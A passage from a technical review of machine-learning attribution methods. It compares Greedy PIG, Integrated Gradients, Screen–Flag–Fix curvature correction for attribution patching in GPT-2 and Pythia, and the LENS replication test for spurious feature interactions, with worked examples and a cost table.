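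Greedy PIG doesn't recover the "exclusive or" pair, because both features score zero until one of them has been fixed. It can also lose a pair that the original ranking keeps, such as the redundant pair in x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃ when k = 2. Once Greedy PIG has fixed x₁ at 1, x₂ no longer changes the output, so x₃ ranks second. Axiotis and colleagues want this result because their goal is a small set of features without duplicates, but an analyst studying interactions may be looking for redundancy.

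Axiotis and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked pixels of 1,466 photographs and measured the network's confidence in its original answer. Averaged over different numbers of pixels, the confidence was 0.85 for Greedy PIG and 0.26 for Integrated Gradients, with 2,000 gradients for each. The difference was small on a table of advertising data. After they retrained a network on each method's top 30 features, its error was 0.451 for Greedy PIG and 0.453 for Integrated Gradients. Neither test measured how many interacting pairs the selected features included.

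The Screen–Flag–Fix procedure by Zhang and Wang corrects estimates of what would happen if an analyst replaced one component inside a language model. Attribution patching estimates this effect by multiplying the slope by the change in the component's activation, δ. Its largest error is usually the curvature term ½δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives with respect to that component's activation. The procedure has three stages:

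1. Screen every component with attribution patching.
2. Flag a component if its curvature term is large relative to its first estimate.
3. Add the curvature term to the flagged estimates, in several small steps if the change is large.

In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest measured effect on a name-completion task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The head's curvature term was 1.32 times the size of the first estimate of its effect, so the procedure flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th. A single correction can overshoot, however. In a Pythia model, one correction raised the average error for the top five components from 22% to 47%, while five smaller steps lowered it to 18%.

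Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. However, the flag depends on the same curvature term as the one-step correction, so an analyst who has calculated the flag can make that correction with almost no extra computation. Selective correction therefore saves more when the correction takes several steps.

The procedure improves each component's own score but does not measure interactions between components. In x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, for example, the slope and curvature for x₁ are both zero at the input, so the correction leaves x₁'s score at zero. Zhang and Wang note that measuring interactions would take a number of Hessian-vector products that grows with the square of the number of components.

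### Costs and remaining blind spots

The table applies each method to three functions that defeat Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero:

- Exclusive or: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃ at (1, 1, 1)
- Opposite: x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ at (1, 1, 1)
- Minimum: min(x₁, x₂) + 0.1x₃ at (1, 3, 1)

The entries are the interacting features that score zero or, for *H-Sets*, are not in the set. The rows for Oh's ranking and Meta-ANOVA assume that all the features vary in the data.

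| Method | Exclusive or | Opposite | Minimum | Cost for 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | x₁, x₂ | x₁ | x₂ | 50 gradients |
| Oh's ranking, 100 rows | None | None | None | 300,000 outputs |
| Meta-ANOVA, first stage, 100 rows | None | None | None | 20 million outputs, for a whole dataset |
| Random Hessian-vector products | None | None | x₁, x₂ | 1,000 products |
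| *H-Sets* | x₁, x₂ | x₃ | x₂ | One Hessian row per feature it searches from |
| Greedy PIG, 10 rounds of 50 steps | x₁, x₂ | None | None | 500 gradients |
| Screen–Flag–Fix, one step | None | x₁ | x₂ | About 1,000 products |

Oh's ranking looks like the best choice for a table with up to a few hundred columns, since it handles all three functions and doesn't need gradients. For networks with many thousands of features, random Hessian-vector products are more practical because their number doesn't have to grow with the number of features. Keeping any feature that ranks highly by either this method or Integrated Gradients would cover more cases than using one alone.

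### False positives in the second stage

Keeping more features also means more false alarms, since a model fits some of the noise in its training data. Gao and Sun address this by checking whether a second model learns the same interaction. Their method, LENS, works as follows:

1. Split the data into three parts and train two models of the same kind, one on each of the first two parts.
2. For each pair of features, set the two features to a grid of values and record the first model's average output in each cell.
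3. Subtract the row and column averages, which leaves only the pattern due to the interaction.
4. Use the third part of the data to test how much of that pattern the second model reproduces.
5. Keep the pair if the reproduced pattern is strong enough, after correcting for the number of pairs tested.

On French motor insurance data, the strongest interaction in the first model was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of the pattern. The second model reproduced only 3% of the fifth strongest interaction, between vehicle age and region. An analyst who relied on the first model's scores would probably have reported both interactions.

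The second model made a large difference in tests with known interactions. One test had 50 features, and so 1,225 pairs, of which only three interacted. When Gao and Sun applied their minimum strength to a single boosted-tree model, about half of the selected pairs were false, compared with about 1% with LENS. Testing all 1,225 pairs took about four minutes on one graphics processor.

The minimum strength is also necessary because two models can make the same small error. LENS requires the reproduced pattern to be at least 2% of the spread in the predictions. With boosted trees on ten benchmark functions, it found 91% of the true pairs above that level and selected no false ones, but it found only 62% of all true pairs. Most of the weak pairs came from interactions among three or more features, which can nearly disappear when the method averages over the other features.

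Replication does not remove errors that both models make for the same reason. In another test, two features interacted and the data also contained a noisy copy of each. The boosted-tree models repeatedly learned interactions involving the copies, and two-thirds of the pairs LENS selected were false. With neural networks, 3% of the selected pairs were false.

Replication matters less to an analyst who only wants to explain one deployed model. If an insurance model raises a customer's price because of an interaction it learned from noise, the interaction still affected the price. The analyst can confirm this effect by calculating the pair's four-term difference in that model.
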